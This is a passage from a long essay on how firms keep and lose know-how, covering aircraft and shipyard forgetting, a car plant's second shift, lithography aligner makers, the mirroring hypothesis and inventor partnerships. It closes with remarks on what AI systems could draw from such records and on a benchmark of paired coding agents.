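This illustrates what a store of knowledge that is never lost would be worth, whether it is a perfectly stable workforce or an AI system that has somehow absorbed what the workers learned. It assumes that the curve continues well beyond anything Benkard observed. Even at 42 aircraft a year, Lockheed's highest rate, experience would settle below 90, so nobody knows how many hours an L-1011 would have taken with experience of 150. It also assumes that old experience stays useful as the product changes, and that a new worker can draw on the store at once. Much of what the line lost was probably practice at particular tasks, which a newcomer would still need however good the store was. The ratio also depends heavily on the rate of forgetting. If the line lost 2% of its experience a month instead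 of 4%, with all else equal, the ratio would be about 1.5.

Building faster is another way to keep experience fresh. Benkard calculated that if Lockheed had made a single model at about 40 a year, the average aircraft would have taken 324,600 hours instead of the actual 381,500. Smoothing the schedule alone, to a steady 20 or so a year with the same mix of models, would have raised the average slightly to 385,100 hours, because Lockheed actually built many aircraft in a busy period when its experience was at its height.

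### Strikes and missing parts

Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski were economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor, in the 1980s and analysed the costs of its MD-80 airliner. They later re-examined both the MD-80 and the L-1011 with Morris Kleiner, a labour economist. In *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue that a study can overestimate the rate of forgetting if it leaves out important events inside the factory. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes the events they added: strikes, parts shortages, and the grounding of aircraft already in service, whose owners might demand spare parts from unfinished aircraft on the line. With these events included, their model closely matched the MD-80's costs without assuming any forgetting. For the L-1011, they had no figures on shortages and used a substitute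 measure. They still found some forgetting there, but much less than Benkard had.

Parts shortages are a serious rival explanation because they are likely to be worst when a factory is trying to speed up, which is when Lockheed's hours peaked. Benkard tested for an effect of the strike and found almost none, but he had very little information on materials.

The critics' evidence from strikes is less damaging. At both companies costs rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. Kleiner, Leonard and Pilarski (2002), in *Do Industrial Relations Affect Plant Performance?*, likewise found that an aircraft maker returned to its earlier level of production within one to four months of strikes and slowdowns. Benkard's figures imply a slower recovery, since a firm would lose about 12% of its experience in three months without output and need nearly a year and a half to regain half of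 that loss. But strikers return to their old jobs, and supervisors had kept working on the line during the strikes, whereas many laid-off workers never return. The quick recoveries are therefore evidence against the idea that experience fades merely with time, but much weaker evidence against Benkard's account of layoffs and reshuffled jobs.

### The Liberty ships

Evidence from American shipyards in the Second World War poses a problem for that account. Argote, Beckman and Epple first reported forgetting in these yards, which built large numbers of Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. Experience seemed to fade even faster there than at Lockheed. According to Benkard, the earlier estimates for shipyards and service franchises implied that only 5–15% of it survived a year. Argote and her colleagues also had figures on hiring and firing, but López and Suné report that these did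 not contribute significantly to the changes in productivity. If workers took the experience with them when they left, turnover should have affected productivity.

One possible answer is that the yards forgot very little. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, compiled new data from US National Archives records and allowed for changes in the mix of ships the yards built. The estimated rates of forgetting were much smaller than earlier estimates and "may well be zero".

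Thompson had already used the archives to question how much the shipbuilders had learned. Earlier studies had lacked good figures on investment in equipment. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) added them, which changed the estimated rate of learning, and found that part of the yards' gains came at the expense of quality. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose along with the amount of equipment and the probability that a ship would develop dangerous fractures (Thompson, 1997 draft). Judged by the learning curve alone, savings that came partly from new machinery and worse ships would have looked like the result of workers' growing skill.

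By 2012 Thompson had extended this criticism to learning curves in general. The Boston Consulting Group had built its business on the claim that costs fall by 20–30% with every doubling of output, "without limit". Thompson accepted that the link between cost and cumulative output is one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but argued that there was too little direct evidence that organisational learning causes it. Two of Wright's three explanations are also consistent with ordinary economies of scale.

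Benkard had hardly any data on capital investment either, so the fall in Lockheed's hours up to aircraft 112 is open to the same objection. The rise that followed is harder to explain this way, since a factory does not lose its machines when orders drop. It is better evidence that the company depended on experience not contained in its drawings and equipment, though parts shortages could still account for much of the rise.

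### Factories that do not forget

Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013), in *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, studied ten years of weekly records from a plant that makes high-technology hardware components and found no evidence that its knowledge depreciated. Two of the four researchers, Epple and Argote, had earlier reported the loss in the Liberty yards, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. Knowledge also passed quickly from older to newer generations of the plant's main product, but the study found no significant transfer between that product and the plant's others. Workers sometimes misapply what they learned on one product to another, and researchers who don't allow for this may mistake the result for forgetting. Lockheed's apparent forgetting after the -500 arrived could have been misapplied knowledge of this kind.

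Repetition may explain the difference between the two plants. The component plant made millions of units, so its workers presumably had few chances to get out of practice, while Lockheed finished four aircraft in its worst year. Benkard did not expect forgetting to matter everywhere. At the time, researchers had documented it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which rely on a lot of labour and have fairly high staff turnover. Egelman and colleagues list six studies that found significant depreciation, including Benkard's, and two that found little or none.

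How long learning lasts also seems to depend on where a firm keeps it. Agrawal and Muthulingam, in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, found that suppliers' quality improvements faded from year to year, but more slowly when the knowledge was embedded in technology than when it was in routines or people. Benkard writes that in chip-making and chemicals, learning comes mainly from engineers who keep adjusting the process, whereas on an aircraft line it comes mainly from workers who get better at their tasks by repeating them. His results are therefore evidence more about the people who assembled the L-1011 than about the engineers who designed it. Even assembly work need not depend so heavily on who does it. At a car plant described in Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn’t*, a new second shift started without the high defect rate the first shift had gone through.

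## A car assembly plant where learning did not depend on individual workers

A car plant repeats each job thousands of times, and its computers record much of what goes wrong, so researchers can look more closely at where the knowledge gained from experience ends up. For *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) obtained such records from a major carmaker's assembly plant. The records cover nearly 200,000 cars made over one model year. They list several hundred operations on each car, with the time of each operation and any problem that arose.

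The carmaker had just redesigned the car for the first time in six years. It had also changed the layout of the line, invested heavily in equipment and reorganised the workers into teams. The equipment then stayed essentially the same all year, which answers much of Thompson's objection that gains in the shipyard studies could have come from new machinery rather than learning.

### Seventy defects per car

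Levitt and colleagues counted defects instead of hours, because the speed of the line depended largely on demand and holidays. In mid-August, when the plant first made more than 100 cars in a week, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had roughly 20, and by the end of the year about 10. (In their introduction they put the fall over the first eight weeks at more than 80%, but a drop from 70 to 20 is closer to 70%.)

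Defects per car closely follow the usual learning curve for labour, with an exponent of 0.3. Each doubling of the number of cars built so far multiplies defects per car by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, which is a learning rate of 19%. A tenfold rise multiplies them by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.50. Cumulative output grew a hundredfold in the first eight weeks, enough to halve defects per car twice, from 70 to about 18.

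The carmaker also audited 15 to 20 finished cars a day, checking hundreds of details from the gap beside the bonnet to whether the headlights came on. The audit scores improved by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, so the cars were getting better and workers had not simply grown tired of reporting problems. The most serious faults declined fastest, so somebody seems to have been directing the improvement at the faults that customers would mind most.

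### The second shift

Seven weeks after the first shift started, the plant added a second shift on the same line. Almost from the start, the second shift had slightly fewer defects per car than the first, and it averaged 5–10% fewer over the year. If the skill had lain mainly in the first-shift workers, the second shift should have started at around 70 defects per car and improved from there. Syverson told Chicago Booth that the second-shift workers were probably also less experienced, because workers at the plant choose their shifts largely by seniority and most senior workers prefer the first.

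After starting low, the second shift's defect rate stayed flat for several weeks while its output rose quickly. The flat rate is even stronger evidence than the low start that learning did not depend on individual workers, because practice normally brings its largest gains at the beginning, and these workers gained hardly any.

During the three weeks when the second shift was building up, the first shift had about 15% more defects than its own learning curve predicted, perhaps because people who had been fixing its problems were busy helping the newcomers. This made the second shift look slightly better by comparison at first, but the second shift kept a small lead after that.

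Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991), in *Organizational Learning Curves*, had already applied the same test at another plant, where less knowledge was passed on. They reasoned that if a plant's technology held all its knowledge, a second shift using the same technology should inherit all of it. The second shift they studied inherited a substantial part, but not all.

Levitt and colleagues also examined absences, which varied a good deal and jumped in mid-November around the opening of deer-hunting season. A 10% increase in absences was associated with only about 1.5% more defects. This is weaker evidence than the second shift, because team members rotated through one another's jobs during the day and could cover for a missing colleague. Knowledge shared by a whole team would survive one person's day off about as well as knowledge built into the equipment.

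A fifth of the stations on the line accounted for more than 80% of the defects, and the bad stations tended to be the same on both shifts. In a given week, nearly two-thirds of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift were also in the worst fifth on the second, compared with the one-fifth expected by chance. Levitt and colleagues take this as a further sign that the workers did not hold all the knowledge. The overlap is good evidence that the defects came from the job or the parts supplied to it. But a hard job would be hard for both crews even if every worker had to learn it alone, so the overlap is weak evidence of where the plant's knowledge was held.

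### How the plant kept what it learned

The plant's software, called the Factory Information System, tracked every car down the line. It took readings directly from some tools, such as the torque a wrench applied to a bolt. It also prompted workers with questions about particular operations and alerted them to defects that needed attention. Managers could see from these records which stations were failing and how often, but usually not why.

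The reasons had to come from the people on the line. Each team was responsible for five consecutive operations and wrote its problems on a whiteboard. The team leader earned slightly more for training the others and gathering information. About every two weeks, managers met with the team to decide which problems to fix and how. According to Chicago Booth, the fixes were mostly piecemeal, such as moving the tools at a workstation or regrouping the steps of a job. There was time for about three of these rounds before the second shift started.

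Once somebody has moved a wrench to a better place, the next worker picks it up there without knowing there was ever a problem. In that sense, the knowledge is in the plant's equipment, records and procedures. In the journal version of the study, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) concluded that the workers did not retain most of the knowledge themselves, although they were important in passing it on.

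All this takes effort, and managers dealt only with problems they could fix at a reasonable cost. But a shift running at capacity built 2,000 to 2,500 cars a week, so even a small improvement paid for itself quickly. Managers have much less reason to make this effort at a plant that builds four airliners in a bad year.

### New variants

The plant began making a second variant of the car 17 weeks into the year and a third 13 weeks later. All three had similar frames and engines, but each needed some different parts and procedures. Defects in the first variant had fallen by 85% by the time the second was introduced. The second began with far more defects than the first had at that point, and took four weeks to come down to the same level. The third never reached that level, and averaged about 16 defects per car over the last 12 weeks of the year, twice as many as the others.

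So a new crew could take over an old product with almost no loss, but an experienced crew had to learn again when the product changed, much as Lockheed's workers did with the L-1011-500. The launch of the third variant, a specialised version of the first, also raised defects in the first by almost 30% for a few weeks. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the launch diverted resources that had been keeping those defects down.

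In *Organizational Responses to Product Cycles*, Adhvaryu, Bassi and colleagues (2023) used daily records from a car plant in Argentina to study how workers deal with a new model. After a typical model change, 13–15% of the parts were new. Defects jumped at once and took about three weeks to return to their old level. Managers could not tell in advance which operations would go wrong. On one model, the new bumper was heavier, and many went on crooked because workers had to hold them up while fastening them. An operator whose job was to help the line with such problems worked out the cause and suggested a hydraulic lift, which nearly eliminated the defects.

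The Argentine plant responded to new models by training more people in problem-solving and promoting them. Reports of solutions from the lower and middle ranks then more than doubled. Adhvaryu and colleagues count these people and their arrangement into teams as part of the "organizational capital" in which the earlier study had located the learning. If they are right, that capital includes a good deal of human skill. The lift solved one problem, but the plant still needs people who can solve the next one. The second shift in the American study tested only whether old solutions carried over, because it inherited a line whose worst problems the first shift had already dealt with.

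### A week of watching

Another possible explanation for the second shift's good start is that its workers had spent the previous week at their future stations, watching the first shift work. People usually pick up tacit knowledge this way, and Levitt and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot rule this explanation out. But they argue that the watchers would have had to absorb in a week what the first shift had taken much longer to learn, and that even perfect copying would have made them only as good as the first shift, not better.

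The first reply is not very convincing, because discovering a trick usually takes much longer than copying it, as the sapphire measurements showed. The second is better, though a lead of 5–10% is small enough to have other causes. The newcomers probably learned something by watching and also benefited from a better line. Either way, within a week they could take over most of what the plant had learned. Skills that need long practice cannot be passed on that quickly, so the plant's progress probably owed little to such skills, unless the newcomers had already acquired them on earlier cars.

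The records could also miss some of what workers know, since they contain only the defects that the plant could detect. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2022) traced nearly 50 million mobile devices back to the assembly line and week that produced them. Every device had passed strict tests. Yet for each percentage-point increase in the share of a line's workers who quit in a given week, the devices made that week were 0.74–0.79% more likely to need repair or replacement later. Devices made just after payday, when many workers left, failed 10.2% more often than those made just before it. The working paper (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a very slightly misplaced battery, which can wear out the screen over long use.

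Payday may also affect the workers who stay, so lost experience may not explain the whole difference. But warranty claims at the car plant covered at most a year after production, so they would mostly not have included slow failures of this kind. The workers there may have contributed more than the defect counts indicate, but the effect would have to be much larger than the one in electronics to be comparable to a fall from 70 defects to 10.

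When Levitt and colleagues allowed for forgetting, they estimated that the car plant lost 3–7% of its experience each week, several times the rate Benkard found at Lockheed. Such a fast loss would be strange if tools and procedures held nearly all of the plant's experience. But allowing for forgetting hardly improved the model's fit to the data, and the new variants raised defects later in the year, which would look like forgetting in such a model.

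### What an AI system could learn from the plant

In the first third of the year alone, the plant recorded nearly a million defects, each with its station, time and car. Nobody has a comparable record of badly clamped pump housings. An AI system could search the plant's records for patterns that a manager making rounds every two weeks would miss, such as a fault at one station that follows a small change in torque at another. It could also read the whiteboards and the revised procedures. Managers had already drawn this part of the plant's knowledge out of the workers and recorded it, so the premise that engineering knowledge is missing from the data does not hold for it. Some of the changes the plant made would also help a robot taking over a station, though a tool rack arranged to suit a person's reach might not.

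The cause of a new problem is harder to find from records. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997) studied how people solved problems with new factory machines and found that different settings offered different clues. The Argentine plant's database could show that bumpers were crooked, but somebody had to notice that a worker was struggling with the weight. A camera might have caught that too. An AI system could also ask the team, as the managers did, but it would still depend on people who knew the work.

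Design offers much less such evidence. A worker who fits bumpers sees the result within minutes and does the same job again on the next car. An engineer who chooses a seal for a new pump may wait months to learn whether it leaks, and by then several other things about the pump will have changed. A company could record these choices and their results, but it would collect fewer cases in years than the car plant collected in a day.

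## Chip lithography equipment makers: knowledge built into how a firm is organised

The car plant kept much of what it learned in its tools and procedures. A firm that designs machines can also keep knowledge in how it divides up its engineers, even if none of them could state it. Henderson and Clark (1990) developed this idea in *Architectural Innovation*, a study of the firms that made photolithographic aligners. These machines printed circuit patterns on silicon and were the forerunners of the lithography machines that very few companies can build today.

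Henderson and Clark distinguish component knowledge, which concerns each part of a product, from architectural knowledge, which concerns how the parts work together. Their example is a maker of large ceiling fans. A portable fan uses much the same parts, but motor size, blade size and housing weight affect one another in new ways. Henderson and Clark call this kind of change an architectural innovation and consider it especially treacherous for established firms. If customers switch to central air conditioning, the fan maker can see that it has a new trade to learn, but a portable fan looks like a smaller version of what it already makes.

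### Five generations of aligner

To print a pattern, a chip maker coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist, shines light onto it through a patterned mask, and strips away the resist that the light has altered. In the 1980s this could happen up to twenty times for one chip, and each layer had to line up precisely with the one before. A machine called an aligner held the mask and wafer in position and exposed the resist to the light.

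Henderson and Clark compiled the research costs and sales of every aligner project from 1962, when work on the first commercial machine began, to 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior design engineer on each project where possible, and sent their draft histories to the interviewees for correction. The basic technology barely changed in those years, although the smallest feature an aligner could print shrank from at least 15 microns to less than half a micron. But a new arrangement of the parts took over four times, and each time a different firm came to lead the market. The shares below are of each generation's total sales up to 1986, adjusted for inflation.

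| Generation | How it worked | Leading firm | That firm's share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | None listed |
| Proximity aligner | Small gap between mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | 21% |
| Scanner | Mirrors scan an image of the mask onto the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | 10% |
| First stepper | Lens projects the image, one area of the wafer at a time | GCA, 55% | 12% |
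| Second stepper | Larger lens, aligned afresh at each area | Nikon, 70% | – |

In nearly every case the old leader had invested heavily in the new generation. Canon came closest to a successful transition, with about a fifth of the scanner market. The figures for the second stepper are less reliable, because it was still new in 1986.

The new machines could be very similar to old ones. According to Chip History's *The Mann 3600 Photo Repeater by GCA Corporation*, GCA already sold a machine for making masks when one of its executives saw how easily it could be turned into a stepper. He expected its main advantage to be finer lines, but a customer saw that it would be even better at aligning successive layers.

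### How a firm comes to know things that nobody states

When an industry is young, engineers have to think about how the parts of a product fit together, because there is no standard design yet. Early cars ran on petrol, electricity or steam, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Once one design becomes standard, engineers stop revisiting these choices and concentrate on improving the parts. Henderson and Clark argue that the firm's knowledge of how the parts fit together then turns into habit.

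Some of this knowledge is built into who talks to whom. A fan maker has its motor and blade groups report to the same supervisor and meet every week, because motor and blade affect each other. The knowledge also shapes what engineers ignore and where they look first when something goes wrong. Those who design the controls learn to ask about the motor's torque and power but not about what it is made of, and when a fan is noisy, engineers check the motor and its housing first. New engineers pick up these habits without learning the reasons for them. An outsider could probably have written most of this down, which would make it relational tacit knowledge in Collins's scheme. Firms are more likely to state what they know about each component, because their engineers constantly revise it.

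The habits work well until something changes the links. In the 1970s one carmaker's engineers used their traditional methods to design a bonnet in a new, stronger steel, which allowed thinner panels. In tests, the engine's vibrations made the bonnet shake. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, although "no one knew quite why", and the engineers, like the makers of Fogbank, had never needed to notice what their methods depended on.

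### "Merely a copy"

Kasper Instruments started in 1968, and by 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners. In those five years its designers reduced the smallest feature their machines could print from 15 microns to 5. But a contact aligner pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner avoided this by holding the mask slightly above the wafer, about 5 microns above the resist according to the website Chip History. The light spread a little in the gap, so the printed pattern was less sharp, but customers got more usable wafers.

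Contact and proximity aligners both had a mechanism for setting the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, it only kept the two apart while they were being lined up. The mask then came down onto the wafer, which made them parallel, so small errors in the mechanism hardly mattered. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism had to hold the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure. Its accuracy depended as much on how it was joined to the rest of the machine as on its own design.

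In 1973 Kasper became the first firm to sell a contact aligner that could also work in proximity mode. It treated the project as a routine extension of its product line and only slightly modified the old mechanism. Nearly half the aligners it sold from 1974 onwards had the new mode, but customers rarely used it. When they complained about accuracy, Kasper attributed many of the problems to distortions from wafer processing, which it believed had been the main source of trouble with its contact aligners. It spent very little time improving the mechanism.

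Canon then introduced a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. A team at Kasper examined it using the criteria they applied to their own machines and called it "merely a copy" of a Kasper aligner. The two machines did have the same components, performing the same functions. The team overlooked the redesigned mechanism because their experience with contact aligners had given them no reason to think it important. Seeing a working TEA laser had helped physicists who wanted to build one, but Kasper's engineers learned nothing from examining Canon's better machine. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

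GCA later made the same mistake with Nikon's stepper, which it also called a copy at first. Even after it recognised the threat, GCA struggled to understand how Nikon achieved its results. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted in with the rest of the machine, but GCA organised its engineers by component and made few of them responsible for how the components interacted. At Perkin-Elmer, engineers comparing the scanner with the stepper correctly forecast how the individual parts would improve, but did not see that better resists and lenses would together give the stepper a decisive advantage.

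Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect, so it can't show how common the effect is. Their interviewees also knew by 1987 which machines had succeeded, and correcting the histories would not have removed that hindsight. Kasper's other problems included trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and several rapid changes of top management. Competition from Perkin-Elmer's scanner, on sale from 1974, must have hurt it too. According to Chip History, the yield (the share of chips made that work) was 10–20% or less with the older aligners and about 70% with the scanner. Even an excellent proximity aligner might therefore not have saved the company.

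Weak incentives are a simpler explanation for such failures, but they don't account for all the evidence. An established firm has less to gain than a newcomer from a product that replaces its own, so economists expect it to invest less in such a product. *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (Henderson, 1993) examined the same industry and found that established firms did invest more than newcomers in incremental improvements, as the theory predicts. But when they tried to exploit more radical changes, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers', which weak incentives to invest don't explain.

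### Do products mirror the organisations that make them?

The programmer Melvin Conway proposed in 1968 that organisations produce designs that copy their own patterns of communication. Researchers now call the general idea the mirroring hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people who work on parts that depend on each other will also have ties, such as regular contact or a shared employer. The organisation could shape the product, or the reverse.

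Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, tested this on a jet engine at Pratt & Whitney. The engine had 54 components, each with its own design team. Experts identified 569 cases in which one component depended on another, and the teams reported which other teams they had asked for technical information. Dependence and contact matched for 90% of the possible pairs, counting each direction separately, but the figure is that high largely because most pairs had neither. Teams were in direct contact in 61% of the cases where the experts saw a dependence and in about 3% of the cases where they saw none.

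So the contacts between teams closely matched the dependences between components, but in 220 cases a team had no direct contact with a team whose component affected its own. Some of the information probably travelled through a third team, or through six further teams whose job was to make the engine work as a whole. Another 74 contacts matched no dependence on the experts' list. Some of these teams may have been dealing with links that the experts had missed, in which case even a careful written map of the engine was incomplete.

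The best evidence that mirroring is common comes from *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016), a review of 142 studies. Fifty of them simply looked for the pattern in firms and industries. Of these, 35 found it clearly, 11 found it in part and 4 did not find it. The strongest evidence against it comes from open collaborative projects, mostly in software, where 10 of 18 studies found no mirroring. Programmers in different parts of the world worked on the same piece of code on the same day. They could see the current state of the code, change it and test the result, so they did much of their coordination through the code itself.

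It is less clear whether mirroring makes products better. Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010), in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, studied a major carmaker and found that vehicle parts had more warranty repairs when their engineers communicated too little for the number of connections between the parts. Hopp told Reliable Plant, a trade publication, that inadequate communication accounted for roughly 20% of design problems. Systems of medium complexity were affected most, because everyone knew the complex ones would be difficult and gave them plenty of attention.

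Other results count against simple mirroring. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Nair (2017), in *The Product Quality Impact of Aligning Buyer-Supplier Network Structure and Product Architecture*, examined carmakers' supplier networks for 12 vehicle systems. They concluded that closely connected suppliers were good for quality when a system was modular, meaning that its parts depended little on one another. Under simple mirroring, such connections should help most where the parts depend heavily on one another. In software, *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (2021), a large study of projects over time, suggests that obeying Conway's rule makes no observable difference.

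### What newcomers lack, and what they are spared

An AI system given the drawings and specifications for every part of an aligner would have much of the component knowledge but little of the architectural knowledge. Colfer and Baldwin describe a case in which explicit specifications were not enough. Chrysler asked a supplier to develop windscreen wipers for the Jeep Cherokee and specified how they should connect to the car. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications, the design failed, and the two firms had to start again. The second attempt succeeded, with face-to-face meetings and daily phone calls. Colfer and Baldwin's review includes ten studies in which firms did badly after dividing up work on the assumption that the parts were more independent than they were.

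Some of this knowledge leaves traces. Gokpinar and colleagues wanted to know which engineers had talked to each other up to five years earlier, but many had since changed jobs or left. The company refused access to emails and phone records as too intrusive, so the researchers inferred these contacts from engineering change orders, the routine records of changes to a design. An AI system could do the same on a larger scale and identify which groups had needed to talk, though often not why.

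An AI system trained on a firm's records could also learn the firm's mistakes. Kasper's records would presumably have blamed many of the complaints about its proximity aligner on wafer processing, and a system trained on them would have tended to make the same diagnosis. Colfer and Baldwin count Henderson and Clark's study among five in which firms made this kind of mistake. In another, reliance on working relationships formed around an older technology led to design flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft.

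In such cases, replacing the people who hold the old knowledge, or at least the structure they work in, could be a gain. Canon and Nikon had nothing to unlearn from contact aligners or first-generation steppers when they overtook Kasper and GCA. But both were experienced makers of lenses and cameras, so they already knew precision engineering. The table also leaves out any newcomers that tried and failed, so it is weak evidence of a newcomer's chances. Colfer and Baldwin found 20 studies in which firms succeeded with a less drastic approach, mostly by keeping engineers who understood more of the product than the firm itself made. They found no studies in which this approach failed, but they suspect this is because researchers prefer to study successful firms.

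An AI system might not need to divide up a design in the same way. Colfer and Baldwin argue that mirroring arises because people have limited attention, so a group working on one part saves effort by ignoring most of the others. A system that could consider the whole aligner at once would have less reason to ignore the gap mechanism. It would still have to find out which links between parts mattered, and changing and testing an aligner takes longer than changing and testing code. Simulation would shorten the process if the model included the right links.

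## Inventors who lose a collaborator: what teams know beyond their members

Kasper and GCA kept knowledge in how they divided up their engineers. Two engineers who have worked together for years may also know things useful only to the two of them, such as how far to trust each other's estimates. The value of this shared knowledge is hard to measure because people tend to leave partnerships that are going badly. An early death ends good and bad partnerships alike, so Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used these deaths in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* to measure what the surviving partner loses.

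"Team-Specific Capital and Innovation" linked US patents to tax records and followed more than 750,000 inventors between 1996 and 2012. The researchers paired each of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents by the year of the death. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches. Before the deaths, the two groups' earnings and patents moved in parallel. The researchers had not matched the co-inventors themselves, so this is a good sign that the deaths caused the later gap between the groups.

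Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning about $7,000 (4%) a year less than they otherwise would have. Their output of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, was 15% lower. The gap opened gradually, probably because inventions take years and survivors keep benefiting from earlier joint work for a while. It opened sooner in fields where one invention follows another quickly. The inventors had still not made up their loss after eight years, whereas a new crew at the car plant needed only about a week to take over most of what the first had learned.

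### A team or a gifted individual?

Disruption at the employer does not seem to explain the survivors' loss. Inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor lost nothing and patented slightly more, perhaps because they got the dead inventor's resources or a promotion. The survivors' loss was also about as large when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company. The survivors' other co-inventors, who had no direct link with the dead inventor, showed no significant loss.

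Another explanation, that the survivors had simply lost a brilliant colleague, is harder to rule out. Survivors lost much more than average when the dead inventor was among the most cited 2%. But they also lost about $2,700 a year when both partners had been in the lowest quarter of the earnings distribution, and about $7,000 when both had been in the highest, so the loss of gifted individuals can't account for the whole effect. Jaravel and colleagues found no significant loss, though, when the survivor had been the higher earner. If partners lost only their way of working together, the higher earner should lose something too, but the estimates for these pairs are too imprecise to show whether that happened.

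Most of the missing patents were ones the partners would have made together. Survivors' patents fell by about 9% on average in the years after the death, but by only about 3% excluding joint patents with the dead (or matched) inventor. So the survivors had learned something from their partners that helped their other work, but the larger loss came from not replacing the joint projects with equally good ones.

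Survivors in places with many inventors in the same specialism found new partners sooner but lost just as much as survivors elsewhere, so the difficulty of finding a good partner probably does not explain the loss. The loss also grew with the time since the partners' first joint patent application. Each additional year added about $980 to the annual loss of earnings and about 2.5 percentage points to the loss of patents, so four more years roughly doubled the average effect. This is a rare field estimate of the value of familiarity within a team, and it suggests that partners become valuable to each other mainly by working together. Jaravel and colleagues do not treat it as proof of cause, since partnerships that began early may have differed in other ways.

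Patents are also a crude record of who works with whom. At least half of the pairs had applied for only one patent together, and on average about six years had passed between their last joint application and the death. Many had probably stopped working together by then, which makes an average loss of 4% surprisingly large. Some employers may also have paid survivors more, or given them better resources, to keep a project going, so the lower earnings would understate the loss.

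These results don't show what the partners knew, but two findings hint that trust was part of it. The loss was about 15% larger for each standard deviation increase in how much team members differed in age, earnings and citations. In some teams of three, one inventor had worked with each of the others before those two worked together. If that inventor died, the others lost 15–30% more than if another member had died.

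### Groups that learned to build a radio

Psychologists have looked more closely at what people learn by working together. *Group versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (Liang, Moreland and Argote, 1995) describes an experiment in which people learned to assemble transistor radios, either alone or in groups of three. A week later, those who had trained together stayed in their groups, those who had trained alone joined new groups of three, and each group had to recall the procedure and build a radio. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

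The researchers attributed this to transactive memory, a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner first described it in couples. If one partner remembers the birthdays and the other the bills, the two together remember more than either could alone, as long as each knows what to ask the other. Judges looked for signs of transactive memory in videotapes of the radio groups, checking whether members remembered different parts of the job, worked together smoothly and trusted one another's knowledge of the radio.

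According to a review by Lewis and Herndon (2011), later research in laboratories and workplaces has consistently found that groups with better transactive memory perform better. In workplaces, this may be partly because success helps people learn what their colleagues are good at. That is less of a concern in the radio experiment, because the researchers decided who trained with whom. But working smoothly and trusting one another are not really memory, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from knowing who knew what. The groups also had to remember only one small product for a week, whereas inventors may build their knowledge of each other over many years.

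Most of what members of the radio groups knew about each other seems possible to write down. A card listing who remembered which step would have recorded a good part of it, so it is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense.

### What a shared memory could replace

Teamwork supplies at least three things that an AI system would have to replace or do without. They are easiest to see in the opening example of the coolant pump.

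Someone on the pump team has to know whom to ask about seals or past failures. An AI system that could search every test report and ask every technician once would need this knowledge much less. It would replace most of the benefit the radio groups got from having members who remembered different steps. It might also have answered many of the questions factories sent Livermore's designers about nicks and scratches, if someone had recorded the earlier answers.

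A team also needs habits of coordination. For example, the designer tells the machinist whenever a wall gets thinner, and nobody changes the seal seat in the week before a test. Some of these habits exist only because team members cannot see what the others are doing, so a single AI system working on the whole pump would not need them. If several systems each worked on part of the pump, a company could write the habits down for them, but it would have to know which ones still mattered, and the aligner makers did not know that.

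More memory does not settle disputes between specialists. A thin wall saves weight but weakens the housing and makes it harder to clamp. A tighter tolerance on the seal seat may make the seal last longer, but it raises the cost of every pump. Software can calculate how much longer the seal will last for each extra euro, but somebody has to decide whether that is worth paying for. Managers could in principle state such preferences in advance, but they often discover them only when two engineers bring them a disagreement.

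Many of these decisions also involve people outside the firm. The customer knows which of its requirements it would relax, and the supplier knows how tight a tolerance its machines can hold. Neither has much reason to tell the whole truth, since the customer wants a low price and the supplier wants a margin for error. The pump company has no record of this information. An AI system could negotiate, but the company would have to let it make promises and the other side would have to believe them.

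### Two agents with the same training

AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, seem well placed to avoid the first two of these problems. Copies of one model start with the same training, a company can give them all the same records, and none of them retires. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such copies work together in software, where results are easy to check.

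Each of the 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same program. The features are compatible, but they usually affect the same or closely related code. In one task, one agent changes how a program stores images while the other adds a backup to the same process. Each agent works on its own copy of the program and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

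Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages to each other, which reduced line-by-line clashes between their changes but did not help significantly overall. In one failed run, the agents agreed on exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Chrysler and its wiper supplier also misunderstood each other despite having an agreed boundary.

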